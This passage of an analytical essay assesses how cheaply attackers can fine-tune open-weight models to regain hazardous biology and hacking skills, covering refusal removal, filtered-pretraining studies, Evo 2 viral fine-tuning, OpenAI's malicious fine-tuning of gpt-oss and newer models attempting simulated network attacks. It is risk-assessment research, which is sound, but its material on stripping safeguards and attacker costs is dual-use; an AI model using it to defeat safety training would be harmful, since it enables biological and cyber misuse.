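EDL also leaves out the work needed to get the questions. Bob has them from the start, but a real attacker might not. For protocol troubleshooting, collecting realistic descriptions of failed experiments could take more work than explaining the faults.

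I would therefore trust EDL most when the models learn from the same kind of data, such as when one model is a filtered version of the other. The price per bit should then be similar for both, so a model that needs ten times as many bits is harder to teach. To compare skills that need different kinds of data, evaluators would have to price the data separately.

### Errors in the test

Test questions that leak into the training data make a skill look easier to teach than it is. Suppose a model can answer 40% of questions like those on a 100-question test, but it has also memorised the answers to 20 of the test questions from its training data. It will get those 20 right and about 32 of the other 80, so it will score 52% and wrongly pass a 50% threshold. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model can learn the same answers from reworded questions.

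A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the hazardous skill. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% after seeing only the answer options.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test but 43.2% on the remaining questions. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have needed no teaching to pass the full test, but some to pass the shortened one.

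In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology text to the training data, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to restore. Training on this text often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that it made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test, since false text shouldn't have taught them the correct facts. An evaluator using these scores to measure teachability would have wrongly concluded that the models were easy to teach.

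Unfamiliarity with the test format can cause the opposite error, making a model look more ignorant than it is. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered to remove hazardous biology. Both models gained only about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at around 10 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model knew less.

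Even a perfect test of knowledge would be a proxy for the skill that evaluators are worried about, so teaching a model to score 50% on the test could cost much less than teaching it the skill.

### Weak training makes a skill look expensive

An evaluator who trains a model badly will need more data than a competent attacker, or will give up on a skill that the attacker could teach. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by searching automatically for good training settings. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. For each model, they then kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

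The study limits how much ability a model can lose because its measure of harm is based on how fully and convincingly the model answers dangerous requests. Without the limit, training could produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much use. Even with the limit, at least one attack worked well on each model, including five with extra defences. The most harmful attack on each model produced a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

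When evaluators try many training runs, one may score well by luck. Suppose 40 runs each produce a model with a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. The best model would typically score around 50% on a 100-question test. Evaluators should therefore retest the best model on new questions before concluding that it reached the threshold.

Averaging the runs overstates the attacker's cost. O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean result of four fine-tuning runs, but an attacker who made four attempts would keep the best one. An upper limit on the attacker's cost should therefore use the best run, as long as it scores about as well on new questions.

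### How studies of tamper resistance report budgets

Most published figures come from studies of tamper resistance, which is how much further training a model's safeguards withstand before they fail. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose new defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since several hundred steps can include thousands of examples.

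Not all of these figures measure the cost of teaching. Hossain and colleagues measure how easily an attacker can stop a model from refusing requests, which may not require the model to learn anything new. O'Brien and colleagues measure how well a model can acquire knowledge that they tried to keep out of its pretraining data, which is much closer to teachability.

Even the length of a training run can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison lists the largest runs in each study, some of which were much longer than the attack needed. If a safeguard failed after 50 steps of a 1,000-step run, the comparison would still list 1,000. Researchers could fix this by testing the model at regular points during training and reporting when it first crossed the threshold. The comparison also lists the largest number of examples and the largest number of steps separately, so a study's two figures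 may come from different experiments.

Some studies don't report how many examples or training steps they used. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss describes extensive fine-tuning but gives neither number. Readers can see how far OpenAI raised the model's scores, but not how much data someone else would need to do the same.

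## How much data have hazardous skills taken in experiments?

OpenAI didn't say how much biology data it used on gpt-oss, but some other teams have reported more fully how much data they used. Their results are easiest to understand when grouped by what the researchers were trying to change. In some experiments, the model could already produce the answer, and training only had to stop it from refusing. In others, the model's developers had kept the knowledge out of pretraining, and the researchers tried to put it back. A few experiments tried to improve a model at long tasks, such as breaking into a network. The amounts of data differ so widely that a single figure for "a hazardous skill" would be meaningless.

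### Willingness to answer

Removing a model's refusals takes the least data. O'Brien and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that even the best tamper-resistant safeguards withstood only dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples. If each example is 500 tokens long, 200 of them come to 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This text only has to train the model to answer, not teach it any biology.

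RAND, an American research organisation, came to a similar conclusion after testing several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Her team also found that the models were quite close in capability to the leading systems, so someone who removed the safeguards would have a powerful tool. Guerra said this was within reach of "many capable actors". She gave no prices or test scores in the interview, and "capable" could describe anyone from a hobbyist programmer to a government laboratory.

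Sources disagree somewhat about how well removing refusals works on the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center, says that removal is uncertain at that scale and can in many cases damage the model. An attacker might then have a model that agrees to everything but gives worse answers.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI largely avoided this problem with the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters. With a little tuning of the training settings, they reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while preserving the model's scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI has far more experience with this kind of training than most attackers, so an amateur might well do more damage to the model's abilities. But the amateur could download a version that a more skilled group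 had retrained.

### Knowledge that developers filtered out

Removing refusals gives an attacker only what the model has already learned. Developers can try to limit what it learns by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, but their training data was filtered differently. The stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list of words associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless, since the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

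The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on hazardous biology. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that scored each possible answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options and pick the one that looked most likely.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with the fine-tuning runs described earlier, of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, while the safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training.

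One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. It worked about as well as filtering until somebody retrained the model, then failed quickly, even when the new training text was encyclopaedia articles with no hazardous biology. Those articles can't have taught the model the hazardous facts, so it must still have had them in its weights. Retraining the filtered models on the same articles didn't increase their hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that filtering had kept most of it out.

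One attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the version that scored each answer separately. It altered the models' internal signals as they processed a question, without changing their weights. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, which seems plausible given how much those shortcuts had inflated scores elsewhere in the study.

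The longest runs would have cost only around $100 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, so an attacker's main difficulty would be finding more text. The attack text contained 150 million distinct tokens, about 0.03% of the 550 billion the models were pretrained on. The experiment shows that this much text of this kind wasn't enough, but it doesn't show how much would have been.

The filter may also have matched the attack unusually well, because O'Brien and colleagues built its word list from the same documents they later used for fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can relearn exactly what a filter removed. But a developer who had to guess what an attacker would care about might leave more of the relevant material in the training data, and the attacker would then have less to teach.

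The models were fairly weak. They had 6.9 billion parameters and no training as chatbots or agents, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology test. The tests covered only factual knowledge. These limits don't make the result wrong, but nobody would choose these models for a serious attack.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the filtered models' ability to use hazardous information in a prompt may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right passage with a search tool can read it without the model.

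### Viruses in a model of DNA

Filtering has done less well in models that read DNA. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence. Its developers filtered its training data to remove viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, users could undo this kind of filtering in the first Evo model by fine-tuning it on the missing viral data. Two teams have measured how far fine-tuning can undo the filtering in Evo 2, both using the version with 7 billion parameters.

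Their main measure is perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L},$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss in bits per letter. Lower is better. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and held back another 12 for testing. As a control, they trained a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria, which were already plentiful in Evo 2's training data. The table gives the median perplexity of each version on the human viruses.

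| Version of Evo 2 | 110 training genomes | 12 held-out genomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model was barely better than guessing, so the filter had worked. Fine-tuning on human viruses then improved prediction by about 0.83 bits per letter on the training genomes but only 0.11 on the held-out ones, so most of what the model learned was specific to the training genomes. Even the control training produced an improvement of 0.04 bits on the held-out genomes. Black and colleagues think this may be related to how they prepared the model, because they had shortened the stretch of DNA it could process at once, which could have damaged the original. The remaining difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

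Their second test, which was closer to something an attacker might want, measured whether the model could tell which mutations help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the versions had seen that virus in training. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen mutation that helps the virus escape above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The original and the control did no better than guessing, while the version trained on human viruses reached 0.59.

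Training on 110 genomes taught Evo 2 something that carried over to a new virus, but not very much. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8, so an attacker with access to it would gain nothing here from the retrained Evo 2. Black and colleagues reply that a single retrained model might help with many other tasks, which is fair, but they didn't test those tasks or whether the model could design new sequences. The shortened input length could also have lowered the scores, since their model processed 4,096 letters at once and the full model can process a million.

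### Close relatives and distant ones

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked more closely at what the training data has to contain. They built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and trained Evo 2 on groups of related viruses. They left out part of each group to test whether what the model learned would transfer to the viruses left out.

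Each of two trials left out one species and trained the model on the rest of its genus, the level of classification just above species. The training sets started from 2,618 and 17,055 sequences. Within 50 training steps, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level the model reached on harmless DNA from its pretraining data. This took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about $2 worth of computing.

Then they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. This was much harder. In one family, 1,000 training steps reduced perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, but it was still higher than on harmless DNA. In the other, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

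The model and the kind of training were the same, but the cost rose from $2 to more than the researchers spent because the training data resembled the test less closely. Species in the same genus often have very similar genomes, so learning one helps a model a lot in learning another. A filter that leaves out a single dangerous species but keeps its close relatives will probably achieve little. An attacker interested in a virus whose genome is public wouldn't need the relatives and could train on the virus itself.

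Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations on a virus. They measured the correlation between its rankings and laboratory results, on which a perfect ranking would score 1 and a useless one 0. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 training steps, which took 28.9 GPU-hours and cost around $87. That put Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered these viruses out of its training data.

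Much of what looks like a new skill bought for less than $100 may already have been in the model. The researchers left Evo 2's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals, on 5,600 laboratory measurements. The probe scored 0.159, almost the same as 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning barely improved that score. The filtered model seems to have learned relevant patterns from other DNA without using them in its ordinary predictions.

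But the probe may overstate Evo 2's knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried the same method on Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on genetic sequences. Evo 2's best score was 52.8% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama at about 0.10. Llama's score can't have come from training on viral DNA, so some of the probe's success must have come from the 5,600 measurements.

A smaller test found a similar result. With only 37 training examples, a probe on the unmodified Evo 2 predicted how deadly different influenza viruses were to mice with a correlation of up to 0.46. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences greatly lowered perplexity but raised this correlation by only about 5%, so low perplexity is a poor guide to this skill. The test covered only influenza, and nobody knows whether the result holds for other viruses.

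All of these scores are far too low for practical use. The retrained model's ranking accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the measured ranking (0.164 squared). Scale AI, whose researchers took part in the study, calls the model's predictions too modest and unreliable to weaponise easily today. The two studies show that fine-tuning can partly undo the filter, but not that it makes Evo 2 dangerous.

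GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow down or deter attackers but don't block them when the data is public. That seems right, though "slow down" covers both the $2 case and the one where 2,000 steps had no effect.

### Why did one filter last longer?

A filter on text held up for 10,000 steps, while a filter on DNA partly failed after 50, but the experiments required different things of the models. Evo 2 only had to get better at predicting sequences, and closely related viruses share long stretches of sequence. The language models had to answer questions about many separate facts. Knowing one of those facts often doesn't help with another, so their task is closer to the skill with $n$ independent pieces described earlier.

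The success criteria differed too. Black and colleagues counted a rise to 0.59 as partial recovery, but few people would be impressed by a similarly small improvement over guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test. Evo 2's filter would have looked strong if Black and colleagues had required a score close to EVEscape's. O'Brien and colleagues' filter might have looked weaker if they had counted any measurable gain as recovery.

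O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. This would explain why other researchers who filtered out toxic and harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that removing refusals takes little training.

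### Halving the data

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data, apparently with little effect. It removed some hazardous documents with a filter it had used for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cuts to those datasets mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had similar scores on general benchmarks but had not had its biology data cut in this way. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

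They infer that an attacker might not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is in some tension with the work on models trained on filtered data, where leaving text out made a large and lasting difference.

A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a fact appears in 10 documents and each has an even chance of surviving the cut. The chance that all 10 disappear is

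$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If a filter instead catches each document with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that it removes all 10 is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. A good filter therefore removes most facts entirely, while halving the data only makes them rarer. Only facts that appear in one or two documents are at much risk from halving. These may well include some of the most specialised laboratory knowledge, but losing them would barely affect scores on a general biology test.

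The comparison with o4-mini is also the weaker experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch with the same design, so the filter was the main difference between them. OpenAI compared two models it had built separately, and other differences between them could have hidden an effect of the missing data. Wallace and colleagues do not rule out that restoring the hazardous documents they removed could help an attacker more than their reinforcement learning did. Those documents would be a better starting point for an attacker than the half of the ordinary biology data that OpenAI had dropped.

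### OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss biology

The gpt-oss study is one of the few in which a developer tried hard to make a strong model more dangerous. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss the way a skilled, well-funded attacker might. They used reinforcement learning on a mix of public and in-house questions, and let the model search the web as it worked. They then compared the trained model with o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model before GPT-5, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

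| Biology test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% (80th percentile) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Free-response questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
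| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 12 experts, 80th percentile | Lower | Significantly higher |

The last test is especially useful because its protocols are unpublished, so a model couldn't simply find the answers online. Experts wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced a mistake and described what would go wrong. Both the original gpt-oss and OpenAI's fine-tuned version beat the other open-weight models on this test, so OpenAI's fine-tuning doesn't explain their lead.

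SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from them. gpt-oss's advantage over those models was probably smaller than the results suggest.

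Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the large gains over the original gpt-oss on some tests to the loss of refusals, which makes the model's existing knowledge available, and to the use of a web browser, which lets it look things up. The gains therefore don't prove that OpenAI taught the model much biology.

The model rarely refused questions that asked it to find errors in protocols, so these questions are a better test of whether the training taught it anything new. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on them.

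These tests consist of questions about laboratory work and don't require anyone to do it. A model could explain every error in a protocol and still be a poor guide for someone with poor manual skills and the wrong equipment. Guerra of RAND points out that information is only one small step towards a biological attack, since the attacker would still have to get materials, build and test the agent, and release it.

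### OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss hacking

The cybersecurity experiment was closer to a test of multi-step skill. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a computer terminal and trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to break into a program or system and recover hidden text. The training set included puzzles from school and college competitions, and the researchers kept professional-level puzzles for the final test.

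The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where completing an attack took many linked steps. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero.

The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, but none added more than 4 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model didn't help, and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one helped only a little.

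Training improved gpt-oss much more at biology than at hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The web browser didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Any large gain therefore had to come from better hacking skill, which the training barely improved.

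Many of the failures reflected general weaknesses in long tasks and had little to do with knowledge of computer security. The model misjudged how long a tool would take, used it incorrectly, ignored hints or gave up on a good approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before the experiment, so 264 more puzzles were unlikely to change it much.

Reinforcement learning directly on the simulated networks would have had no complete successes to reward, at least without hints. A trainer could reward partial progress or supply demonstrations, but someone would first have to design those rewards or produce the demonstrations.

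An attacker could instead give the model more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

I don't think this is strong evidence that hacking is hard to teach. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The tools were simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite other work in which more elaborate setups, such as several copies of a model dividing up the task, improved results. Another team with more puzzles and better tools might have done much better.

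### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved since gpt-oss, and some can now carry out long attacks without an attacker teaching them how. Forkast, a technology news site, describes a test of Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2, on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in the test.

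The tests were different, so this result isn't directly comparable with the scores of zero on OpenAI's networks, but it shows how quickly a finding about gpt-oss can lose relevance. An attacker who lacked the resources to teach gpt-oss to break into a network may now be able to download a model that sometimes succeeds.

It is hard to say how much more capable further training would make models like this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation practices they proposed for the particular risks of open weights, and most met none. Developers therefore have little evidence about whether OpenAI's results apply to newer models.

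### Which skills have been cheap to teach?

It clearly takes little data to train a model to answer hazardous questions when it already has the knowledge, which is the ordinary case. Many teams have removed refusals this way. The main doubt is how much ability the largest models lose in the process.

Learning to predict a virus's sequence has also taken little data when that data included the virus's close relatives, but it was considerably harder without them. Predictions about mutations, which are more useful, improved only modestly. I would be wary of saying that either Evo 2 study recovered a dangerous skill with little data, since neither made the model good enough to help an attacker much.

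Factual knowledge has taken a lot of data to restore after thorough filtering, at least in a small language model. Multi-step hacking and finding errors in laboratory protocols have also been hard to teach. But each conclusion rests mostly on one team's failure to do better. The conclusions would be much more convincing if several independent teams made serious attempts with more data and stronger models and also failed.

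The reason for a low score therefore helps a developer judge how long the score will stay low. If the score is low because the model refuses, it could rise within a day of release. If the model lacks specialised facts, much depends on whether an attacker can collect the missing text. If it often loses track of what it is doing in long tasks, attackers may do better to wait for the next open-weight model than to train this one.

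## Do stronger models need fewer examples?

Experiments on hazardous skills go out of date as models improve. In 2025, gpt-oss learned very little from OpenAI's 264 hacking puzzles, but a newer model might learn more from the same puzzles. If stronger models need fewer examples, a small group will be able to afford to teach some skills that are too expensive for it today, even if it has no more money or expertise.

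A model can be stronger because it has more parameters, or because its developers pretrained it on more or better text. Trainers also keep finding better ways to fine-tune. Published results often mix these changes together, but they affect risk differently. A better fine-tuning method makes every public model easier to teach, including old ones, whereas attackers benefit from gains in size and pretraining only when somebody releases a new model.

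### Larger models

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining is worth in units of data. They trained some models on Python code alone and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python was scarce, it closely followed the formula

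$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

Take a model with 100 million parameters and fine-tune it on 10 million characters of Python. The formula gives a $D_T$ of about 380 million characters. If the model had a billion parameters instead, it could reach the same $D_T$ with less Python, because the data can shrink by a factor of

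$$10^{\,\beta/\alpha} = 10^{\,0.38/0.18} \approx 130.$$

That leaves about 77,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 words of ordinary English. Hernandez and colleagues round the factor to 100.

In the formula, a tenfold larger model raises $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying the Python by 130 has the same effect, since $130^{0.18}$ is about 2.4. The factor of 130 is so high mainly because extra fine-tuning data helped so little, not because the larger model learned 130 times as much from each character. Most of what helped these models predict Python had come from pretraining.

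The exchange rate also depends heavily on the pretraining data. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096 and $\beta$ stayed the same. By the same calculation, a tenfold larger model would then need about 9,000 times less Python. This makes the exchange rate too unstable for forecasting an attacker's budget. The experiments also covered only Python and measured how well models predicted the next token, not whether they could complete a task.

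Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, came closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise, and fitted the test loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $X$ is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each task. If $X$ doubles, $D$ can fall by a factor of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ without changing the loss. The table applies this to their results for full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

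| Task | Reduction in examples when model size doubles | Reduction when pretraining data doubles |
|---|---:|---:|
| English–German translation | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| English–Chinese translation | 5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Summarising news in several languages | 7-fold | 2.4-fold |

Zhang and colleagues varied model size and pretraining data separately, so their results are decent evidence that size itself helps. But the smallest datasets behind these figures had 100,000 examples, and the formula may not hold for someone with 500. Like the older formula, it also gives implausible results when adding examples barely helps. This happened with LoRA on English–Chinese translation, where the formula implies that each doubling of model size cuts the number of examples needed more than 5,000-fold.

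Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found a less consistent pattern with smaller datasets. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, they fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths, coding and general conversation, using the whole of each dataset, then a quarter of it, and so on down to 1/256. Larger models generally did better with the same amount of data, but with the smallest amounts a smaller model sometimes did better. This complicates the claim that larger models need fewer examples, because an attacker with only a few hundred examples would have about this little data.

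The effect of adding examples also depended on the skill. Conversation improved quickly up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that, while models of every size kept improving at maths as the researchers added data. The 33-billion-parameter model also improved fairly steadily at coding, but the smaller models' results were erratic.

Dong and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of all three kinds of data. When data was scarce, the mixture usually worked better than a single kind, and larger models gained more from it in maths and conversation. An attacker with few hazardous examples might therefore get better results by adding ordinary ones, though Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

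### Better pretraining

By early 2025, training a model to do maths no longer seemed to require so much data. The model s1-32B, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 worked solutions, outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. It also used a technique that controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 817 problems with detailed solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When other copies were trained on much larger public datasets, the score rose to 50.2% with 114,000 examples and fell to 6.5% with a different set of 100,000.

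It seems unlikely that 817 problems taught the model competition maths from scratch. Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the maths in pretraining, and that the examples taught it to apply that maths in long, careful solutions. To test this, they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 problems. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its developers had pretrained it on weaker data, particularly for maths and code. After training, the older model scored 10.0%, which is lower than the newer model's score before training on any of the examples.

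The comparison rules out size as the explanation. Pretraining is the most likely cause, although the two models had also received different training as chat assistants, which may explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues' results support this. Their largest LLaMA had about as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, yet on far easier maths problems it was still improving with more data.

Another possible explanation is that the newer model's training data included the exam. The 2024 AIME was already public, and Ye and colleagues drew some of their training problems from past exams. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that the model scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which had only just taken place. That is lower than its 57.1% on the 2024 exam, but still much too high for memorised answers to explain most of the improvement.

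If better pretraining keeps reducing the number of examples a model needs, it is natural to ask whether the number can fall to almost nothing. The formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) suggests a limit. It gives the loss after pretraining and fine-tuning as

$$L = \left(G + A\,p^{-a}\right) f^{-b} + E,$$

where $p$ is one more than the number of pretraining tokens, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with $A$ but leaves $G$ alone. It can therefore reduce the fine-tuning data needed by at most a factor of

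$$\left(\frac{G+A}{G}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With invented values of $G = 1$, $A = 9$ and $b = 0.5$, the limit is 100. A skill that took 10,000 examples without pretraining would still take at least 100, however much text of the same kind the developer added. A different kind of text could change the constants, so a developer who added material close to the skill might need fewer than 100 examples.

Related material may help less than people expect, though. When Hernandez and colleagues added other programming languages to pretraining, the benefit before any fine-tuning on Python was worth about ten times as much Python data as it had been without those languages, a smaller gain than they had expected. If hazardous fields behave similarly, pretraining a model on related science would make it easier to teach, but text on the hazardous subject itself would still help much more.

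### Better training methods

Choosing better examples can greatly reduce how many a trainer needs. s1-32B was trained on 1,000 examples picked from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Choosing the 1,000 at random, or by only one simple criterion, made results on the AIME around 30% worse on average. Training on the whole pool gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000.

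Ye and colleagues tested the effects of the problems and the solutions separately, using sets of 500 examples. Replacing easy problems with hard ones raised the AIME score by 16 percentage points. Keeping the same problems but replacing sketchy solutions with well-organised, carefully checked ones made a difference of about 15 points.

Selecting examples carefully works for reinforcement learning too. *LIMR* (2025) matched the results of training on a full maths dataset by using less than a sixth of it, while a random subset of the same size did much worse. Trainers can also get more examples out of the same problems. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) turned 90 examples into as many as 900 by varying the instructions around each problem, so the number of examples could be counted as either 90 or 900.

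These numbers don't include the work of finding good examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that existing models could solve too easily. They took many of the solutions from stronger models, which is a form of distillation, and then studied the solutions to work out what made a good one. An attacker who wanted 817 equally good examples of protocol troubleshooting wouldn't have tens of millions of problems to choose from. The number of examples needed can therefore fall much more than the attacker's total effort.

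Ye and colleagues released their dataset, so anyone can now train a model on the 817 maths problems without repeating the search.

### Training on a single example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, repeatedly on one problem. Its score on a test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

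The model could usually solve that problem before any training. It could also nearly solve another problem that worked well on its own, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The last step was to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, and the original model gave that answer in 58% of its attempts. The official answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so the training rewarded the model for a small mistake. The model can't have learned much new mathematics from this.

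In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model only to make its output more varied. The score still rose by 27.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the gain from training on the single problem. They also found that much of the gain from some examples may have come from correcting how the model formatted its answers. METR would call such formatting failures spurious.

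Nearly every problem tested worked about as well, so success didn't depend on finding an unusually good one. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. OpenAI would have faced the same obstacle on its simulated networks.

Training on a single example can still involve a lot of training. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every training step and kept improving on the test for more than 1,000 steps, so it made over a million attempts. A computer can check a million numerical answers quickly, but a biologist who spent one minute grading each laboratory plan would need about eight years of full-time work to grade a million of them.

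The result shows how little data it can take to bring out a latent skill, but it is almost no evidence about teaching a skill the model lacks. It is also weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples, because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and the right pretraining needed one example, while LLaMA models more than 20 times as large kept benefiting from thousands.

### Specialist knowledge

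Maths may be unusually well suited to learning from few examples. A model can often work out a mathematical answer from general principles, but it can't deduce what temperature a particular enzyme needs. Ye and colleagues' explanation depends on the model having learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and developers may have deliberately prevented that in a hazardous field.

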